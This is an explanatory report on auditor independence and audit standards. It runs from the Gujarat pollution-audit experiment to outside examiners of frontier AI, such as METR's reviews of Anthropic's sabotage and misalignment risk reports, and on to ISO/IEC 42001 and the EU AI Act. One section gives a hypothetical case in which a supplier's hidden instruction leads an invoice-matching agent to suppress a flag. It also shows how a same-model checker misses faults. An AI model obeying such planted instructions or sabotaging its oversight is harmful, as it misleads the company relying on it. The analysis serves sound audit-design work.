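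The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them still exceeded the limit afterwards. These plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on them, and they might have achieved little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

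### Why the existing safeguards failed

Even the control auditors were regulated. The state required each four-person team to have specified scientific qualifications and to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and the regulator could void its reports for other clients.

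The three-year limit was formally stricter than the US rotation rules because it applied to the whole firm. Yet auditors still reported nearly 29 false passes per 100 readings. A firm that had to leave one plant needed others to hire it, so a reputation for leniency remained valuable.

The threat of losing certification was weak because the regulator rarely learned that a report was false. It believed the audits were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Control plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

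An independent auditor is of limited use if the worst offenders can avoid the audit, and the existing rules also did not guarantee that an audit reached the regulator. About 30% of plants submitted no report in any given year, even though they could be closed for it. Some were probably exempt or had shut down, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants in the control group withheld their reports. The reforms did not significantly raise the submission rate.

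### Was it independence or supervision?

The experiment is strong but indirect evidence that auditors should not depend on their clients for work, though it is often cited as proof. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, presents it in roughly that way, writing that "independent audits" produce more accurate reports. Random assignment and central payment made the auditors more independent of the plants, but the treatment also included back-checks and pay for accuracy, which made them more accountable to someone else. Every treated plant received all of these measures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of independence from that of accountability.

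Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. Without back-checks, auditors could have pocketed the higher pay or shared it with the plant. Without random assignment, they would still have competed for clients by being lenient, even with back-checks. And at the old price, randomly assigned auditors would not have had enough money to do the work.

The accuracy bonuses began a year after the other reforms, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change that year could have contributed.

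The pollution readings were also unusually easy to check, because a second person could visit the same pipe and measure the same pollutant for a modest sum. It would be harder to back-check an auditor's judgement that the developer of a hiring tool had tested it adequately, since two competent people might honestly disagree. Where back-checks are impractical, an audit scheme has to rely more on independence, and the experiment provides no estimate of how well independence works alone.

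The state nonetheless found the results persuasive. According to 3ie, the regulator adopted guidelines in January 2015 under which it assigns environmental auditors at random and has their work double-checked.

### Other evidence on payment and rotation

Studies in other industries also find that auditors tend to favour whoever pays them, though these studies are less conclusive because the payer was not assigned at random. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer at factories they had personally visited before. Part of the difference could reflect real conditions, for example if better-run factories are more willing to pay for their own audits.

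Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, offer a closer comparison because two agencies often rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. One would expect this pattern if the prospect of fees influenced the ratings, whereas a difference caused by method alone would not obviously grow with the money involved.

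The case for changing audit firms is weaker. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation during the debate over Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress did not adopt it. In Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), a researcher named Hatfield describes a study, carried out with two other academics, that compared rotating the firm with rotating only the individual auditor. They found that auditors and clients grew more familiar over time, but replacing the whole firm brought no significant extra benefit. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, objects in the same article that a new partner inherits the firm's relationship with the client, including any other services the firm sells to that client.

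Both could be right. Replacing a partner may break up a friendship without changing the firm's incentive to keep a profitable client. Replacing the firm does not remove that incentive either if the client chooses the successor, as the three-year limit in Gujarat illustrates.

### What independence costs

A new auditor knows less about the client. Hatfield estimates that a new partner takes two to three years to get up to speed, and that a new firm may need a year longer. On that estimate, a lead partner who must leave after five years spends around half of them learning. A newcomer might notice something a predecessor had stopped questioning, but might also miss a problem that only someone familiar with the business would recognise.

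The size of this drawback depends on how complicated the work is. An auditor in Gujarat could measure an unfamiliar factory's waste water without long training. For more complex audits, such as those of a large company's accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest that a scheme could assign auditors for longer than a year, so they have time to use what they learn.

Strict rules can also leave a company with few auditors to choose from. Large multinationals need a firm that can work in many countries, and some of the few that qualify may already sell them services that disqualify the firm as their auditor. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that one company's audit committee told the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, that the restrictions left it with no choice of auditor. Hohl denies any intention to weaken the rules, which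 he is reviewing partly because private equity firms are buying stakes in accounting firms. The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) reports that the SEC will not propose new rules before 2027.

Independent auditors also cost more if they do the work properly. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what control plants paid, and the back-checks added further costs. The old audits were cheap largely because auditors skipped much of the work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about US$1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and produced benefits worth about US$7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the estimates rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the plants' costs.

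## How independent are the people who audit AI?

Companies that sell shares to the US public must have an outside auditor, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly decide for themselves whether outsiders may examine them. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, developers took part voluntarily and negotiated a separate, confidential contract with each examiner. Developers could influence the timing and scope of the work and how much of it others could read. An examiner who hoped to test the next model also had to stay on good terms with the developer, even if no fee was at stake.

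### Who examines frontier AI

Government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms do most of the outside work.

| Examiner | Who selects it | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | The developer agrees to take part | Taxpayers | Often models before release, with some non-public information | Terms are rarely public, and few detailed reports appear |
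| Non-profits | The developer invites them | Donors, and in some cases developers | Ranges from the public product to internal data | The contract, which may let the developer redact or veto |
| Commercial firms | The developer hires them | Mostly the developer | Varies with the job | The contract, which outsiders rarely see |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources. Both have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Neither needs a developer's money, but in January 2026 both still needed a developer's consent to test its models. AISI publishes more about its methods and findings than other government bodies do, but the amount is still limited.

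The best-known non-profits are METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo's staff at only 15 to 20 people and METR's at 21 to 50. They estimate that all the specialised bodies together, including the government ones, employ a few hundred people on frontier AI.

Among commercial firms, Irregular evaluates models, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break their safeguards. A much larger company, the consultancy Accenture, has now joined them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture also advises businesses on adopting AI, so a reader would want to know what other business it does with Anthropic. US rules on financial auditors exist partly to reveal such ties.

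Developers have occasionally tested each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A rival has the skill to do this well and has no fee from the other company to lose. But it has a commercial interest in the result, and it knows that the other company is about to report on its models in turn.

Examiners usually had limited access. Many could only send questions to a model and read the answers, sometimes through the same interface that customers use. Tests before release rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days. Some developers changed the model during the test, which invalidated earlier results, or substituted a weaker version when their servers were busy. Examiners almost never saw training data, and few saw a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.

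Eight groups, including METR, SecureBio and Brundage's own organisation, AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. AVERI's main contribution so far is the proposal for frontier AI auditing. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge still lets each company choose its own.

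### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the best-documented case of an outsider examining a frontier developer, and METR is unusually well placed to be independent. Donors provide nearly all its income, though it also receives money from AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026, it reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Developers do give it large amounts of free tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models.

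The first of these reviews concerned sabotage. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report. METR then obtained more non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review were revised several times. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance.

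That judgement was useful because an outsider had read the redacted passages and could vouch for the redactions. But METR had also helped to improve the report it was reviewing, and it acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. When METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed five redactions individually. It judged that disclosing any of them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, but it suggested a fuller label for one and had a reservation about some of the information withheld.

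METR was much more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR wrote an updated review, but advised readers to use the original.

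METR has also described how its need for access affects what it writes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. None of them had a right to approve the public report. However, any company could withdraw unannounced before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did. METR contested redactions only when they seemed important enough. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships.

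Few auditors admit that they have incentives to be gentle, and METR's admission makes its reports easier to trust. It also confirms that an examiner can have these incentives without taking any money.

### The August 2026 risk report and the November assessment

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

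The other review was part of a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic paid no fee but gave METR free tokens. The data included the computing power used in each kind of training, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

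METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or three times the old one.

METR also criticised Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains how the public and private versions of the August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure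 could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nobody outside the company could have made that comparison without access to the private version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This removed much of the support for METR's conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

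Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors would value details of how a leading laboratory trains its models. But Mowshowitz points out that the material it removed included an analysis of bottlenecks. Anyone who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue therefore has to rely on METR's judgement where the evidence matters most.

The forms of dependence that financial regulators worry about were present to very different degrees.

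| Form of dependence | METR's position in the November assessment |
|---|---|
| Selection and dismissal | Anthropic let METR in and could decline to do so again |
| Payment | No fee, but free tokens |
| Repeat business | No income to lose, but future access depends on the relationship |
| Other services | No paid consulting for AI companies |
| Auditing one's own work | Slight: METR prototyped the idea behind many developers' safety frameworks |
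| Access and publication | Anthropic supplied the data and could redact it, but METR could publish its conclusions |

METR avoided the financial ties that seem to have corrupted the audits in Gujarat. Its remaining ties all came from Anthropic's control over information. So far, they have not stopped METR from publishing criticism that a nervous examiner would have left out. An outsider would find it hard to judge whether they have softened other findings.

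### Why access and independence pull against each other

Only someone inside an AI developer can find out how it trains its models or what its unreleased models can do. Employees have that access, but the company can dismiss them. Boeing employees who did certification work for the US aviation regulator were in the same position. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of them perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

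An outside examiner doesn't risk losing a job at the company, but it needs the company's permission to work there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have worked in Anthropic's offices since October 2026, using company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But people who need the company's laptops and permissions to do their work arguably do depend on it operationally.

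At the other extreme, a journalist with an ordinary subscription can publish anything, and the developer can do little about it. But the journalist will not learn that the figure in a private report differs from the public one.

Examiners with deeper access also tend to be able to show less of their reasoning, because more of it rests on confidential material. The October review used little beyond Anthropic's own report, and the company redacted nothing, although it could have vetoed the whole text. The November assessment used far more internal data, and METR could not publish most of its key evidence, even though the terms were better for METR.

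Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this is a serious problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a developer can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra also considers much of the talk of "auditing" premature, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She would rather have outsiders investigate the risks as scientists and produce new evidence.

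That approach would reduce the need for trust, but it works less well when the most informative evidence is a trade secret. Someone other than the examiner could then read the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full METR report.

Access and independence conflict partly because developers grant access as a favour. Aviation inspectors don't depend on a manufacturer's goodwill in the same way, because the manufacturer needs their agency's approval to stay in business. An AI examiner with a legal right of access could offend a developer and still examine its next model. The examiner would probably still have to keep trade secrets out of its public report.

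### Grading independence on three scales

Most rules treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* instead proposes three scales, each from 0 to 3, for audits of AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision. The scales cover who controls the auditor (the "principal"), which technical components an AI auditor shares with the system it judges (the "substrate"), and the evidence.

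| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor's AI share with the audited system? | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, but not the agent |
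| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents records before logging them |
| 3 | A party such as a regulator appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and independent data | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor whom the auditee controls may approve anything, an auditor that shares the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and false records can mislead even an honest, competent auditor. A regulator's auditor would therefore get 0 overall if it used the auditee's model to read logs that the agent had written about itself.

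The scale for shared components is the new idea. Companies increasingly use AI to check AI, and two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes. If the agent and its checker each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Suppose an agent and its checker each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults escape both, but if their misses are perfectly correlated, 10% do and the checker adds nothing. The paper cites a panel of nine AI judges, from seven families of models, that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which roughly 5% of faults would escape both the agent and the checker. Adding more checkers of the same kind has limited value, because at a correlation of *ρ* even an unlimited number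 provide only as much information as 1/*ρ* independent ones.

The paper applies the scales to an agent that matches a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags any mismatches. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent obeys it by suppressing a flag. The company's internal audit team runs a second agent, built on the same model, to repeat the matching from the provider's logs.

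The internal team gets 1 for control, because it works for the company, and 1 for evidence, because an operator could rewrite the logs. It gets 0 for shared components, so its overall grade is 0. The hidden instruction will probably fool the second agent too. The paper assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause that affects both agents. The second agent then catches only about 10% of the faults the first one missed. If the team reports 60% of what it catches, about 6% of the missed faults are reported. The team detects no cases where an operator has altered the logs.

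An outside firm could repeat the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed set of rules, using records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It would get 2 for control, because the company pays it, and 3 on the other scales, for an overall grade of 2. In the paper's model, such a firm reports about 77% of the suppressed flags that the agent missed and 90% of the altered logs.

These percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured in real audits. The direction of the gap is believable, but its size depends on how similar two models' mistakes are, and there is little good evidence on that. Taking the lowest grade also assumes that a 1 on one scale is about as bad as a 1 on another. The paper acknowledges that the scales must meet this requirement and that it has not proved they do. The scales also do not measure whether the auditor asked the right questions.

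METR's November assessment would be awkward to grade because it examined a company's research rather than a single agent. Its control grade would fall between 2 and 3, since Anthropic paid no fee but no third party appointed METR or gave it enforceable access. Its evidence grade would probably be 1 because the evidence came from Anthropic's records. METR used its free tokens mostly for data analysis, so it may have relied on Claude to study Claude's developer. That would lower the grade for shared components unless people or fixed calculations repeated the important steps. Under the paper's rule, the overall grade could not have exceeded the evidence grade, even with perfect funding.

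### Public auditors or private auditors under public oversight?

Government auditors don't have to win clients, and a legislature can give them powers that no contract provides, such as entering a company or demanding its records. They can draw on security expertise that private groups lack and may be able to pass findings directly to someone with authority to act. AISI's size suggests that a government can build a capable team if it is willing to pay for one.

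Brundage and colleagues nonetheless prefer private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, under public oversight. They doubt that governments can match private salaries or keep up with the technology. They also want auditors to be free of political influence, a reasonable concern when governments see their own country's AI companies as strategic assets.

Their main warning comes from aviation, where the US regulator delegated more and more work until Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. The regulator lacked expertise and had come to depend on the company it regulated. This is a good argument against weak public auditors, but a weak regulator would also struggle to supervise private ones.

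Under their proposal, a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects US financial auditors, would hold AI auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation for poor work. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

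Financial auditing is an imperfect model for AI auditing. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, and both fees gave the firm a reason to keep its client happy. PCAOB inspectors still find auditors who follow procedures without looking hard for problems. Some of the proposal's contributors also work for organisations that might carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo, although they did not have to endorse every claim.

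An auditor's independence depends largely on who pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, industry levies, business customers and funds run by a regulator as alternatives to the developer, but recommend none of them until there is more research. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate information about the losses they cover, but less reason to care about a catastrophe so large that it would exceed the policy's limit or bankrupt them.

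Whether auditors are public or private may matter less than who assigns and pays them. In Gujarat, private firms reported more honestly once someone other than the plant they audited assigned, paid and checked them. A government could try something similar with AI auditors, but it would need a large enough pool to choose from. The whole field has a few hundred specialists, many of them at organisations that already work closely with the developers, so random assignment would often pick someone the company knows well.

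## What standard is an audit held to, and does one exist for AI?

Even an independent auditor needs something to judge a developer against. The second condition is adherence to a standard or certification, but Davis and colleagues found that very few AI audits even mention one. The condition also leaves unclear who must adhere to what, since some standards cover how auditors work and others set requirements for auditees.

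### Rules for auditors and rules for auditees

Finance separates the criteria for a company's accounts from the standards for auditing them. Accounting standards govern how a company draws up its accounts, including when it may count a sale as income. ICAEW gives the International Financial Reporting Standards as an example of such criteria. Auditing standards govern how the auditor plans the work, how much evidence to gather and what to put in the report. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting standards, and the PCAOB writes the auditing standards for firms that audit listed companies.

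A company that records next year's sales this year breaks the accounting rules, and an auditor who reports this has done the job properly. An auditor who signs off on the accounts without checking them breaks the auditing rules, even if the accounts are accurate.

In American usage, a company's accounts have to follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and its auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS). The terms are easy to mix up. Lam and colleagues, who model their proposal on financial auditing, write that accounts should conform to "generally accepted accounting standards (GAAS)".

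Davis and colleagues seem to want both a standard for how auditors work and a standard for what auditees must meet. Their original wording asks for a systematic and traceable process, which applies to the auditor, while their complaint that AI auditors choose among 33 qualities is about what the auditee must meet. The field could establish one of these standards and still lack the other.

AI auditors already have rules of conduct to choose from. ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, covers almost any subject except historical financial information, so an accountant could follow it when examining a hiring tool. It assumes that the practitioner obeys a code of ethics with independence rules and belongs to a firm with a quality-control system, or meets requirements at least as demanding. Competent non-accountants may use it on the same terms. An auditor who follows ISAE 3000 therefore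 largely meets the independence condition too. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 serves a similar purpose for outside evaluations of AI. AI still mostly lacks agreed criteria for the auditee.

### What makes criteria suitable

ISAE 3000 requires criteria to have five characteristics. The last column gives invented examples of criteria for an audit of the hiring tool, each lacking one of the five.

| Characteristic | What it means | A criterion that would fail |
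|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended users make decisions | The tool ranks each application within two seconds |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Selection rates are similar for men and women (with no check of ethnic groups) |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | The developer tests for bias often enough |
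| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | The gap between groups is below 10% in the month the developer picks |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | The tool scores at least 0.7 on an index that the report does not explain |

Reliability is probably the hardest to achieve for AI. To test whether a law is precise enough to use as criteria, ICAEW suggests that the auditor ask whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both be "properly prepared" under it. If so, the law is too vague, and the company's managers must write down how they interpret it before anyone can give assurance. The auditor then judges the company against both the law and that interpretation.

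Precise criteria can also conflict. ICAEW's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Similarly, a hiring tool can meet one measure of fairness by selecting equal shares of two groups, yet fail another by making more mistakes about one of them. Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, so an auditor cannot get around unsuitable criteria by offering less assurance.

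An auditor does not always need a published standard. ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from the law, or from recognised experts who follow a transparent due process, provided they are relevant to the users and nothing suggests they are unsuitable. It also allows criteria written for a single engagement, as long as the result does not mislead the intended users. Ideally, those users or whoever commissioned the work will have agreed that the criteria suit their purposes. The report must warn readers that the result may not suit any other purpose.

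Suppose a hospital commissions an audit of an AI tool that reads X-rays, and agrees with the auditor on how many fractures the tool may miss among the hospital's own patients. The audit could satisfy ISAE 3000 yet fail a strict reading of the second condition, because the limit does not come from a published standard. The hospital might also learn more from it than from a general certificate. But another hospital could not use the result to compare the tool with a rival audited against different limits.

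A published standard is not always enough. ICAEW says that ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, is not suitable on its own as criteria for assurance. Someone first has to convert it into control objectives specific to the organisation.

### The certification chain

The closest thing to a general AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system. According to the think tank CEPA, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits and issue the certificates.

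A customer who relies on a certificate also has to trust the certifier, so a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). It includes a compulsory annex on how long an audit should take, worked examples, and a template for the certificate. The annex on time matters because certification bodies compete for clients, and an auditor can offer a lower price by doing less work, as the private auditors in Gujarat apparently did.

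ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard in both senses of the word. It sets out how a certifier should audit a developer, and an accreditation body can use it as criteria for assessing the certifier. Accreditation bodies in turn review one another.

Anthropic's certificate is an example of this chain. In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO did not publish ISO/IEC 42006 until about six months later, so Schellman's accreditation must have been based on other requirements. The United Kingdom's national accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI), the first certifier under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme, only in January 2026.

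By August 2026, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM also held certificates, according to CEPA. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page says the company's management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models. The page does not name the certifier, which a reader would need to know to check the rest of the chain. It lists the certificate under "Our accreditations", along with other certificates, an auditor's report on OpenAI's security controls and a badge for a self-assessment, which involves no outside auditor. None of these is an accreditation in ISO's sense.

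A certification body can also lack accreditation for the standard it certifies against. Linford & Company is an accredited certification body, but its *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* page states that it is not currently accredited for this standard and that no certificate it issues under the scheme is accredited. The disclosure is honest, but a buyer who sees only the certificate may not think to ask whether it is accredited.

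### Why a certified developer can release an unsafe model

CEPA notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will give accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. This is because the standard covers how a company manages its AI. It sets no maximum error rate and does not specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. Two developers could both identify the same risk, document it and assign someone to handle it, and both could keep their certificates even if one accepted the risk and the other refused to.

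The company also decides which parts of its business the management system covers. CEPA reports that the large technology companies obtained certification for parts of their AI operations. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between. Frontier developers release several models in that time, so most of the models a customer uses under a certificate may not have existed when the certifier did its main audit.

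Anthropic described its certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing risk, and said the framework includes "rigorous testing" to check that systems behave as intended. This description is fair if readers understand that the certifier checked whether Anthropic had a process for testing. Someone reading quickly could think the certifier had confirmed that Claude behaves as intended.

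ISO treats product certification as separate from management system certification. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a management system certificate can contribute to a product certification scheme, which follows another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and may award a mark of conformity. But a product scheme needs criteria for the product, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not supply them.

There are still good reasons to audit how a company works. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, point out that an attack on a model's training data may leave no visible trace in the finished model, so an auditor has to look at how the developer collected and protected the data. They compare AI with medicines, where nobody can tell from the final pill alone whether it is safe. But medicine regulators also require evidence about the pill itself, and a management certificate provides no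 equivalent evidence about the AI system.

### Europe's standards and conformity assessment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further by setting legal requirements for individual AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including most hiring tools. These systems must, among other things, be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. As the European Commission explains, it asks the recognised European standards bodies to write them, reviews the results and, if satisfied, publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows such a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

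Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. This is sometimes an independent audit, but under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a hiring tool checks its own quality management and technical documentation and then declares that the tool complies. The law therefore sets criteria for the tool but does not require an independent auditor. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that EU governments designate for this work, mainly assess some biometric systems and products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside assessment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) overstates their role when it describes them as responsible for evaluating systems used in fields such as employment and education.

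The law was also in place before most of the standards were. The high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI inside regulated products. In June 2026, the European Parliament and then the Council, which represents national governments, approved an amendment that delayed both dates. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to the "delayed preparation of standards" and partly to the late creation of national frameworks for conformity assessment. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL shows the effect of the amendment.

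| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One standard, EN 18286, is now ready. It covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems. The European bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 are not a substitute. BSI (2026) found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality standard, matched the Act's article on quality management as written. For example, neither requires a strategy for complying with the law.

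EN 18286 is closer to the Act than ISO/IEC 42001, but both are about how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one part of a broader suite. A provider of a hiring tool can now gain a presumption that its quality management is adequate, but not that the tool is accurate enough.

In November 2026, the European Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) after an inquiry into how open and inclusive the bodies' process for writing these standards was. ISAE 3000 presumes that experts' criteria are suitable partly because the experts followed a transparent due process. If outsiders cannot see who argued for a requirement or who weakened it, an auditor has less reason to assume it is neutral.

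### A code of practice, two state laws and a private standard

The AI Act covers general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude in a separate chapter, whose duties have applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules do not directly cover these models. No harmonised standard exists for them yet, so independent experts drafted a code of practice for the Commission. Developers may sign the code and use it to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. For the most capable models, the code calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

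The code is more specific than a law but still leaves room for interpretation. It requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance about it. Over a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) used legal interpretation to work out what this commitment means and turned the least clear part into a detailed checklist. Auditors can apply a checklist much more consistently than a general commitment. The code also leaves each developer to decide and justify how much risk is acceptable, which is where an outside standard would help most.

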